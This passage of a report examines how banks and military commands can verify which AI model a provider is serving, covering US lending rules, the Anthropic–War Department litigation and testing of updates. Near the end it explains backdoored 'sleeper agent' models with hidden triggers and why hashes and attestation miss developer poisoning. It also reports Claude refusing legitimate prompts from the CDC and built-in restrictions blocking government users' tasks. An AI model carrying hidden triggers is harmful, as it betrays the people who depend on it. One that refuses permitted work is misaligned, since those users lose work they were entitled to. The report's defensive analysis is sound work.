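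The alternative is to retest only if the model's behaviour has changed by more than some threshold. The bank then has to choose what to measure, and that choice can decide whether it retests. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen looks like a different model when judged by how often it picks the original's next token, but similar versions of two newer Qwen models score much the same as the originals on general tests.

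For a lender, the natural measure is how many recommendations change. The bank could keep a random sample of past applications and run them again after each update. If 299 applications all get the same recommendation as before, it can be 95 percent confident that the update affects fewer than 1 percent of cases. (The unchanged model may also flip a few borderline cases between runs, so the bank has to measure that first.)

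Someone still has to justify the 1 percent limit. With 10,000 applications a month, it allows 100 applicants a month to get a different recommendation because of a software update. If self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants and all the changes fall on them, one in ten of them gets a different recommendation. The bank would therefore need 299 cases from each group it cares about.

A bank can avoid the worst of both rules by deciding in advance how to treat each kind of change:

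| What changed | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The weights or their precision | runs all the tests again |
| The system prompt, filters or settings | reruns the tests of recommendations and fairness |
| One component, such as the part that reads images | reruns the tests that use it, such as those with photographed pay slips |
| The serving software or hardware | reruns the sample of past applications |
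| The job, such as a new type of loan | tests the new cases, even though the model is the same |
| Something, but the provider won't say what | runs all the tests again |

The short rerun after software changes is useful because nobody knows beforehand which maintenance is harmless, as Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 showed. The rerun would have a good chance of catching a fault that affects one request in ten, but it wouldn't reliably catch one that affects one in a hundred.

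### Watching outcomes instead

A bank could arguably skip most of this verification and directly measure what it cares about, which is whether its loans are repaid and its applicants are treated fairly. If the results stay good, it hardly matters which model produced them. The bank can monitor outcomes without the provider's help, and doing so can reveal problems that no identity check would, such as a recession that makes an unchanged model's judgments worse.

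Loan defaults are a slow way to detect a substituted model. Suppose 1 percent of the bank's borrowers normally fall seriously behind within a year, and a substituted model raises that to 1.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the bank would have to compare about 7,700 loans made under each model. If it makes 6,000 loans a month, it needs five or six weeks to make that many and another year to see how they turn out. By then it would have made nearly 80,000 loans with the new model, and about 400 more borrowers than usual would have fallen seriously behind or would do so within a year of borrowing.

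The default rate also excludes applicants the bank refused. A creditworthy applicant who is turned down has no loan to repay, so the default rate could be very low even if the model wrongly refuses Black applicants.

Without waiting for defaults, the bank can track how many applications the model approves, how this varies between groups, and how often loan officers overrule it. If the approval rate fell from 60 to 55 percent, the bank would have a good chance of noticing after about 1,500 applications, which it receives in less than a week. This monitoring is cheap, and a bank should do it regardless of what it knows about the model's identity.

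A bank that monitors a model's mortgage decisions still needs identity records to explain changes in the results. If approvals drop in June, the cause could be a new model, a new filter, or a change in who is applying. A bank that logged the configuration behind each answer could compare applications from before and after a configuration change. Without those logs, it might spend weeks studying the housing market when the drop was caused by the provider editing a system prompt.

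Monitoring is a much poorer substitute in the staff officer's case. Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake in one plan out of 500, such as routing a brigade over a bridge that can't carry its vehicles, and the command uses it for 20 plans a year. The mistake would take 25 years on average to show up in the record, and the command can't accept it even once. Officers can review each plan before anyone moves, as the section chiefs did at Fort Polk, and this works whichever model wrote the plan. But the review depends on tired people spotting an error that looks plausible.

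The command can test the model in advance on simulated operations, where a collapsed bridge harms no one. It would need 1,497 plans without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the disaster rate is below one in 500. That result would apply only to the configuration that wrote those plans, so the command would have to confirm before each real operation that it was still using the same one.

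## Loan decisions: what lenders must know about their models

Lenders used models to judge borrowers long before language models existed. The simplest kind is a scorecard, which awards points for things like years in the current job, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Many lenders have switched to machine-learning scores, which combine more data in more complicated ways and often come from a vendor. The same application normally gets the same score every time. Vendors such as FICO number the versions of their scores, so a lender usually knows which version it used.

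Language models read pay slips and bank statements, draft memos for the loan file and letters to applicants, and sometimes recommend a decision. Their mistakes can also affect scoring, because a misread pay slip can put the wrong income into a sound scorecard.

It's hard to tell how often language models influence credit decisions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, reported in December 2025 that some banks were using sophisticated models to improve underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Those could just be machine-learning scoring models. The OCC's spring 2026 report said it expected that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's law firm memo *OCC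 Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). (Agentic AI carries out tasks as well as writing text.) That wording suggests some banks had started but the practice wasn't yet common. By November, the OCC (2026) listed credit decisions among the normal activities where its examiners might come across AI.

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have also been questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks use Chinese technology, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank that knows its model only by a reseller's product name may not be able to answer that question.

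### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011 and is known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve published the new version, known as SR 26-2, as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, issues the same guidance to national banks and withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

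For a model that comes from a vendor, the agencies describe sound practice roughly like this:

- The bank learns how the model works, what data went into it and how well it performs, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.
- The bank validates the model, or hires someone to do it, normally before first use.
- The bank keeps comparing the model's output with what actually happens, to see whether the model is still accurate and fit for purpose.
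- If the bank customises the model, it documents and justifies the changes.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It has no legal force, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Examiners can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or engages in "unsafe or unsound practices".

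The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They also fit poorly with the guidance's definition of a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates", since a language model often returns text.

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets buys a credit score from one vendor and uses a hosted language model to recommend loan decisions. The guidance covers the credit score, which might change every few years, but not the language model, which the provider can change at any time. The bank has to decide for itself how to govern the language model, using its existing risk practices as a guide.

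Bankers disagree about what this means. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the revision and said the framework is often used to evaluate banks' use of AI, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, rejects the common reading that regulators are stepping back. It argues that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. It's probably right about the regulators' motive, since the agencies gave much the same explanation. The exclusion may also matter less than it seems to, because the guidance has little binding force even where it applies.

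A bank could voluntarily apply the vendor principles to its language model, but it would soon need to know more about the model's identity than its provider discloses. The agencies say, for instance, that how often a bank validates a model should depend partly on how often the model changes. They also allow a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, as long as the bank limits the use or monitors the model more closely. A lender whose provider has silently switched models is also using a model it hasn't validated, but it doesn't know to take these precautions. SR 26-2 gives no advice on checking that a vendor is still running the model the bank validated.

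### What regulators have added since

In April, the agencies promised to publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as a plan in June, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The request would only collect views, not impose rules.

On 4 November, the OCC published something more concrete, a framework for its own examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces the framework. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new official term for AI, adopted following an executive order. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, but it doesn't name the model. Banks don't have to follow the framework. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026),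 the OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess themselves either.

Still, it gives banks an idea of what examiners may ask. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is for and reassess its risks before deploying it and again after a material change. It may also review privacy again when the model or provider changes, and adapt its validation to a model that a third party continuously updates. The summary uses "may" or "could" for nearly all of these steps. More importantly for hosted models, a bank can't take any of them in response to a change it hasn't noticed.

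Smaller banks will face similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use to inspect banks' AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The rules on vendors in general are loosening. In September, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third parties, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities. But the guidance would drop the current lists of things to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors, and it would let a bank use a vendor that can't share the information the bank asks for, if other factors make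 up for that.

The proposal also defines a higher-risk vendor partly by what would happen "if disrupted". That covers a payment system that goes down, but a bank that followed the definition literally could overlook the risk of a model swap, because the answers keep arriving. Comments on the proposal are open until 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period* (2026).

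### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. The reasons must be ones that the lender actually relied on, and it isn't enough to write that the applicant didn't reach the pass mark.

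In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that this duty covers "black box" algorithms, according to regreport.info's *Bureau clarifies that complex algorithms in credit models still subject to ECOA* (2022). FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis of that circular, notes that lenders are responsible even if a third party supplies the underwriting model. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau told lenders that they can't just tick a reason on its sample form if that reason doesn't fit the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

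The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It was one of nearly 70 documents withdrawn together, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Lenders must still explain what their algorithms did. The circulars only interpreted that duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, and both still apply.

The bureau has since amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The largest removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule by using a seemingly neutral practice that harmed one group more than others. Consumer advocates are angry about this, as the title of NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*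 shows.

The amendment matters for silent model changes because they are likely to cause this kind of accidental harm. If an update made a model harsher on people paid in cash, and most of those people in the bank's area were immigrants, Regulation B would no longer treat the uneven effect as discrimination in itself. (The Fair Housing Act, a separate law, also covers mortgages.) The notice of reasons may then be an applicant's first sign of a problem, provided the reasons are true.

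### Why the reasons depend on the model

With a scorecard, a lender can calculate the reasons. One accepted method is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Let *p*ⱼ be the applicant's points for characteristic *j*, and *a*ⱼ the average points for it among people at or just above the pass mark. The shortfall is

*d*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ

and the lender reports the characteristics with the largest shortfalls. Now suppose the lender has two scorecards with two characteristics each and a pass mark of 70, and runs the same application through both:

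| Scorecard | Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just-passing points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | existing debts | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| A | years in current job | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| B | existing debts | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| B | years in current job | 5 | 35 | 30 |

The applicant gets 35 points and a refusal either way. Under scorecard A the main reason is debt, and under B it is a short time in the job. If the lender doesn't know which scorecard it used, it can't tell from the application or the score which reason to give in the refusal letter. If it gives the wrong one, the applicant could spend a year paying off a car loan when staying in the same job would have helped more.

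A language model has no points to compare. The lender can ask it for its reasons, but the explanation is just more generated text, and it may not match whatever drove the recommendation. A better approach is to change one fact at a time and run the application again. Let *A*(*x*) be the probability that the model recommends approving application *x*, and *x*ⱼ the same application with fact *j* changed to something acceptable. The effect of fact *j* is

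*e*ⱼ = *A*(*x*ⱼ) − *A*(*x*)

Say the model recommends approval in 10 percent of runs on the original application. With the debts removed this rises to 75 percent, and with two more years in the job it rises to 20 percent. The effects are 0.65 and 0.10, so debt was the main reason. (Facts can also interact, in which case changing them one at a time won't give the full picture.)

All these runs have to use the model that made the recommendation, with the same prompt and settings. If the provider has changed the model since then, the lender is explaining a model it did not use for the decision. The new model might even recommend approving the original application, which would leave the lender without reasons for the refusal.

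This problem gets worse with time because Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, while the GPT-5 snapshot described earlier will be gone after about 16 months. The safest approach is to run the tests when the model makes the recommendation and store the results in the loan file.

Lenders can also arrange the work so that less depends on the model. If the language model only copies figures from the pay slips and the lender applies a fixed scorecard to them, the reasons for the decision come from the scorecard, and a clerk can check the figures against the documents. It then hardly matters which model read the pay slips, as long as it read them correctly. A loan officer provides similar protection by studying the whole file and writing down their own reasons, but not by approving the model's recommendation in thirty seconds, because the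 reasons then still come from the model.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score is "high-risk", unless its purpose is to detect fraud. This includes systems that assess mortgage applicants, but not those that assess companies applying for business loans. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act have moved the date to 2 December 2027.

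Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the scoring system or sells it under its own name. That company must test the system, document its version and build in automatic logs. A lender that uses the system must monitor it and keep the logs, generally for at least six months, though banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. A person refused a loan can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

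A lender that uses a general-purpose model to judge applicants, when the model wasn't sold for credit scoring, can take on the developer's duties for the resulting system. These include a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects whether the system still complies. The lender would therefore be responsible for reassessing a system that someone else can modify without telling it. If the lender uses the model only to copy figures from documents, the system may stay out of the high-risk category because the task is narrow and procedural, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

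Applicants in the EU already have some rights to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In a February 2025 ruling involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A lender would struggle to give that explanation if it didn't know which model it had used.

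### Ten thousand applications and an unannounced change

The bank from earlier sections receives 10,000 mortgage applications a month and approves 60 percent of them. It validated its hosted model in March. On 1 June the provider makes an unannounced change that alters 3 percent of the recommendations. This example assumes that loan officers follow the recommendations.

In June, 300 people get a different decision from the one they would have got in May. Say 200 of them are now refused a mortgage and the other 100 are now granted one. These decisions aren't necessarily errors, because the new configuration might be better than the old one. Another 3,900 people would have been refused either way, but some of them may now get the wrong reasons, as with the two scorecards. In a sense, the change affects everyone, because nobody validated the configuration that produced all 10,000 recommendations.

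Most of the bank's records wouldn't reveal the change:

- The log of which model the bank requested shows the same name all month, and so does the "model" field in the responses.
- The provider's change log has no entry.
- The number of input tokens on the bill would rise if the provider had lengthened a hidden system prompt, but a change to the weights would leave no trace there.
- The approval rate falls from 60 to 59 percent. Two ordinary months would differ by at least that much about one time in seven, by chance alone. If the change had flipped 150 people each way, the rate wouldn't have moved at all.
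- Defaults show up far too late, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The bank could detect the change by rerunning past applications. Suppose it reruns the same 299 every week and knows that the unchanged model reverses its decision on about 1 percent of them because some cases are borderline. It would normally see about 3 reversals, but about 12 after the change. If it investigates whenever there are 7 or more, it would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the change at the next rerun, with one or two false alarms a year. By that rerun, at most about 70 people would have received a different decision, instead of 300.

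The bank then has to find those people. If the provider still offers the old configuration, the bank can rerun all of June's applications through it and compare the results. This would turn up about 400 differences, the 300 real ones and roughly 100 borderline cases. At 20 minutes each, a loan officer would need about 130 hours to review them. If the old configuration is gone, the bank could have its staff reread all 4,100 refusals, which would take nearly 1,400 hours. That would show what the staff think of those applications, but not what the validated model would have recommended.

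Either repair requires a log of every prompt, document, setting and answer. The log alone wouldn't have detected the change, but without it the bank couldn't rerun its June loan decisions.

### Which checks a lender can afford

These are rough monthly costs for the same bank, using the prices from earlier sections:

| Check | Cost a month | Would it catch the June change? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing token counts with the bill | almost nothing | only if a hidden prompt got longer or shorter |
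| Weekly behavioural fingerprint | under $5 | probably, if the weights changed a lot |
| Weekly rerun of 299 past applications | about $10 on a cheap hosted model, $390 on GPT-6 Astra | very likely, within a week or so |
| Repeating 59 of the month's runs | about $4, plus engineers | yes, for an open model whose provider cooperates |
| Hardware attestation | about $17 extra | yes, if the report covers whatever changed |
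| Mathematical proof for every application | around $4,000 | yes, if the weights changed |
| Running the model itself | $480 or more, plus engineers | the provider couldn't have made the change |

A bank that issues thousands of mortgages a month can afford the computing for almost all of these checks. Closed models are a bigger obstacle, because the checks in the bottom four rows are mostly unavailable for them. A lender that uses a closed model is left with the top three and good logs. If it can run only one check, the weekly rerun is the best choice, because it measures what the lender cares about and works whether the provider changed the weights, the prompt or a filter.

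A credit union with 200 applications a month could also afford the rerun, though it would send the model more test applications each week than it receives from real people in a month. Staff time is a bigger problem than the model bill, since someone has to review the changed decisions and choose how to respond. Small lenders could share that work. Morrison Foerster notes that the agencies' proposed third-party guidance would let banks rely on a consortium to manage vendor risk. A group of credit unions that use the same hosted model could pay one auditor to rerun one set of applications for all of them. Each would still have to test its own prompts and filters, because the auditor's results wouldn't cover those.

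## Military use: who controls the model after it is approved

A bank's provider can change a hosted model at any time. A military command can have much more control, because it can run the model on a classified network that the developer can't reach. Anthropic and the US War Department (the Pentagon) have spent most of 2026 in court, partly over how much influence the developer still has over a model used this way.

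### From the developer to the staff officer

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best public account of how a commercial model reaches such a network. Judge Rita Lin took much of it from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, so it is one side's description. But the government didn't rebut it, and relied on the part about testing in its own arguments.

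Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users. They arrive like this:

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the department test the model's security and its answers to prompts that imitate real work. They compare the answers with a baseline and with what people wrote. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
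3. The department approves the model for operational use. From then on, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
4. When Anthropic has something better, it trains a new model to replace the old one completely, and the testing starts again.

The weights are fixed after the third step, but the rest of the served configuration isn't. In a typical arrangement, changes can happen at several points:

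| Who | What they can change | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | the weights of the next version, including what it refuses to do | anyone who hashes the files can see that they differ, but not what the difference does |
| Cloud company or integrator | precision, system prompt, filters, tools, serving software | the department, if its contract gives it access |
| The command that runs the network | which approved version is in use, who may use it, which documents it can search | the command's own administrators |
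| Staff officer | the request and the attached files | whoever reads the logs |

The integrator, which fits the model into the software that officers use, is easy to overlook. It could use the system prompt to tell the model to write shorter plans, and the model might then leave out a warning that a bridge on the route has a weight limit. The hash of the weights and the product name the officer sees would stay the same, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing about the change.

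The name "Claude" also covers products that leave Anthropic with different amounts of control. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't read and which can't affect the answer. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, because its configuration didn't suit the agency's work. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests bad faith by anyone.

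### How a contract dispute became a security dispute

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth answered that no vendor should be able to veto lawful military operations.

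Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions on the department's systems and couldn't see whether anyone was breaking them.

After Anthropic refused the department's final terms, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations were meant to keep Claude out of sensitive military systems, whether the department bought it directly or through a contractor.

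The department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. According to the court record, contractors had supplied products that contained Claude, or that they had built with its help, to varying degrees. To carry out the order, a command first has to identify which of its tools, such as planning tools, run on Claude.

### Whether Anthropic could interfere during an operation

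Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might "degrade as new data is introduced". In a declaration of 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

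A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the department's "true concern" was the risk that Anthropic would supply a deliberately poisoned new version, not the company's live access. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

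Anthropic seems to have been right that it had no remote off switch for the classified systems. An independent engineer's report would be better evidence than a company executive's statement, but the department runs those systems or pays the people who do, and it produced no evidence that Anthropic could access them.

The answer is less clear outside those systems. The designations also affected contractors, whose programmers may well use the ordinary commercial Claude, which runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anthropic can change that service. In the spring of 2026 it made three changes to its programming tool that customers complained about for weeks, though none was sabotage. The claim that Anthropic can't touch the model is therefore true of a copy inside a classified network, but not of the hosted service.

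Weights don't change by themselves, and a deployed model doesn't learn from new data unless somebody trains it, which is a simpler answer to Michael's worry about degradation. The model can still become less useful as the world changes, for instance if an army replaces the vehicles the model learned about.

### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns adversaries who might "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, for instance by maliciously adding an unwanted function. She held that the law covers covert acts, and that arguing openly over a contract isn't one. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and hadn't given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after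 the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin didn't say that the department has to use Claude. It remains free to buy from somebody else.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case, No. 26-1049, which concerned the broader definition of risk in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read that definition as covering anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

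Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door and no remote kill switch. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports a similar argument from the May hearing, that AI will be "totally different" in three months. On this view, holding a copy of today's Claude doesn't free the department from Anthropic, because it will soon need a newer version.

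The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This could happen without a kill switch too, because a model that Anthropic has trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even on an isolated network. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. At least one of those episodes, at the Centers for Disease Control, involved the commercial version, so that episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

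Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought "manipulate" had to mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive because it was listed alongside words like "sabotage", so it didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

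The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the department's side, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. That seems right, but every company that sells the department a closed model poses the same risk, which is why Lin thought it couldn't justify singling one out.

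On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

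### Which of the claims a technical check could settle

The two sides mixed claims about machines with claims about contracts. Only the claims about machines can be settled by inspecting anything:

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can switch Claude off remotely | inspecting the network, and checking whether the software ever has to contact Anthropic |
| The model changes after approval | hashing the weights again and comparing |
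| The model in use is the one the department tested | custody of the weights, or attestation if a contractor runs the machine |
| A new version might refuse a lawful order | testing that version on such orders, then checking that it is the one in use |
| A new version might contain hidden sabotage | nothing reliably, though testing helps |
| Anthropic forbids certain uses | the contract |
| Anthropic might not supply the next version | the contract, and having a second supplier |

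The second check is simple enough to run every day, and a command that holds the files can run it without help. If an integrator runs the server, the command is in much the same position as the bank, and a signed hardware report would be better evidence than the integrator's word.

A matching hash wouldn't have helped the two sides agree on autonomous weapons. They could have agreed on every technical fact in the table and still disagreed about who should decide how the department uses Claude.

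A developer can do little to enforce its terms of use once someone else holds the model's weights. In 2024, a group of Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's open Llama model. It isn't clear whether the army ever used the tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but because Meta had published the weights, it could do little more than object. Anthropic's legal position on a classified network was stronger because it had a contract with an identifiable customer, but its technical position was not very different.

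### What US rules require before use

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and parts of it also apply to less independent weapons. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the whole weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

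The directive doesn't ban such weapons. Using one that passed its tests and complied with the laws of war could be a "lawful use", which is why Anthropic's restriction mattered to both sides.

The directive calls for regression testing after a change, which means rerunning earlier tests to check whether anything has stopped working. If the change gives the weapon new ways of operating, testers have to examine those as well. This works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can often tell which functions an update affects. It works less well for a language model such as Claude, because a new version replaces the old one entirely. Any behaviour might have changed, and testers can check only a sample of behaviours.

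The staff officer's planning model isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, even though a bad plan could kill as many people as a faulty missile. The model goes through the department's security approval and whatever evaluation the command or the department chooses to run, as Claude Gov did.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the department to write a policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must cover threats such as tampering with models and attacks through suppliers, as well as standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress also asked for a security framework for AI contractors and a common method of assessing models, and ordered the department to keep out AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer.

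None of these provisions expressly requires a supplier to prove which model is running, and neither does Directive 3000.09. The department could easily add such a requirement to its AI security policy, since it is hard to guard against tampering without a record of the untampered model. For weapons, the military's ordinary records of which software is installed on which equipment help establish which model is running. For a planning tool that a contractor hosts, the record may contain only a product name.

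### Fixed versions and fast updates

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which also called for "any lawful use" in contracts, Hegseth told the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That is very fast for a department that has often taken years to approve software.

Militaries have good reasons to replace an approved model quickly. An older model may plan worse than the one the enemy is using, and it may be easier to trick with instructions hidden in a captured document. It may also have flaws that testing has already revealed. If the tests showed that it mishandles travel times, it will keep doing so until it is replaced.

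But thorough testing doesn't fit easily into 30 days. Ruling out a disaster rate of one plan in 500 takes 1,497 simulated plans, as calculated earlier. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each plan, that comes to 499 hours, or about three officers working full time for a month. If a new version comes out every three months, the command needs roughly 2,000 hours a year, or about one full-time officer. A department with hundreds of thousands of staff can spare that, provided it tests centrally instead of having each brigade run its own tests.

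Testing also means always being a little behind. If a developer releases a version every *T* days and testing takes *t* days, with *t* less than *T*, the command is using an older version for a share

*t* / *T*

of the time. With a release every 90 days and 30 days of testing, this is a third. A command that skips the tests gets that third back, but for the first weeks of each version it is finding out during real operations what the model gets wrong.

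A command that holds the weights can avoid some of this trade-off. It can keep using the approved version while it tests the new one, and go back to the old version if the new one performs poorly. It can also forbid version changes during an operation, so that the same model plans movements on the first day and the fifth. With a hosted model, the provider decides how long the old version stays available.

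As with the bank's model, a change to the serving software probably needs only a short rerun of past tasks, so the command can fix a security hole within hours. New weights are rarely that urgent unless the current model turns out to have a dangerous fault, and even then the safest immediate step is usually to go back to the previous version or stop using the model, not to rush an untested one into use.

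Katsas's remark about amber is fair if it means that the department can't keep one version forever. It is a weaker reason to fear the vendor's control over each update, because the department decides when to install it. Anthropic could offer a bad version, but the department would have to test it, approve it and put it on the network.

### Tampered and undisclosed weights

Those tests might miss a poisoned update, as the government assumes in its final argument. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

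A saboteur would choose a less obvious trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁴ (ten million billion) possibilities, too many for anyone to find it by trying them. A planning model could pass all 1,497 simulated operations and still send a brigade the wrong way when those four words appear in an order.

Hashes and attestation can't detect poisoning by the developer. The poisoned model's hash would match the one the developer signed, and the hardware would correctly report that the department was running the model it had been sold. If someone else altered the weights before delivery, such as an employee of the integrator, the altered files would fail the check. The department argued that Anthropic might poison a model, but Lin saw no concrete reason to suspect the company of sabotage, so tampering before delivery may be the more useful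 threat to plan for.

Undisclosed foreign weights are a different problem. A contractor could take an open Chinese model, train it a little further on military documents and sell it as its own. The ban on DeepSeek could be enforced only if somebody noticed. The contractor itself might not know where the model came from if it bought it from a subcontractor.

On an isolated network, the model can't send data out by itself, but it can still do harm through what it writes, such as code with a hidden flaw or advice that is subtly worse on some subjects. Some older file formats for weights also pose a cruder risk, because they can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. Newer formats avoid this by holding only numbers.

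A contractor's signed list of ingredients would reveal the model's origin if the contractor was honest and well informed. A department with custody of the weights can check for itself. Let *u* be the weights of the supplied model and *v* those of a suspected original with the same design, each written as one long list of numbers. Their similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

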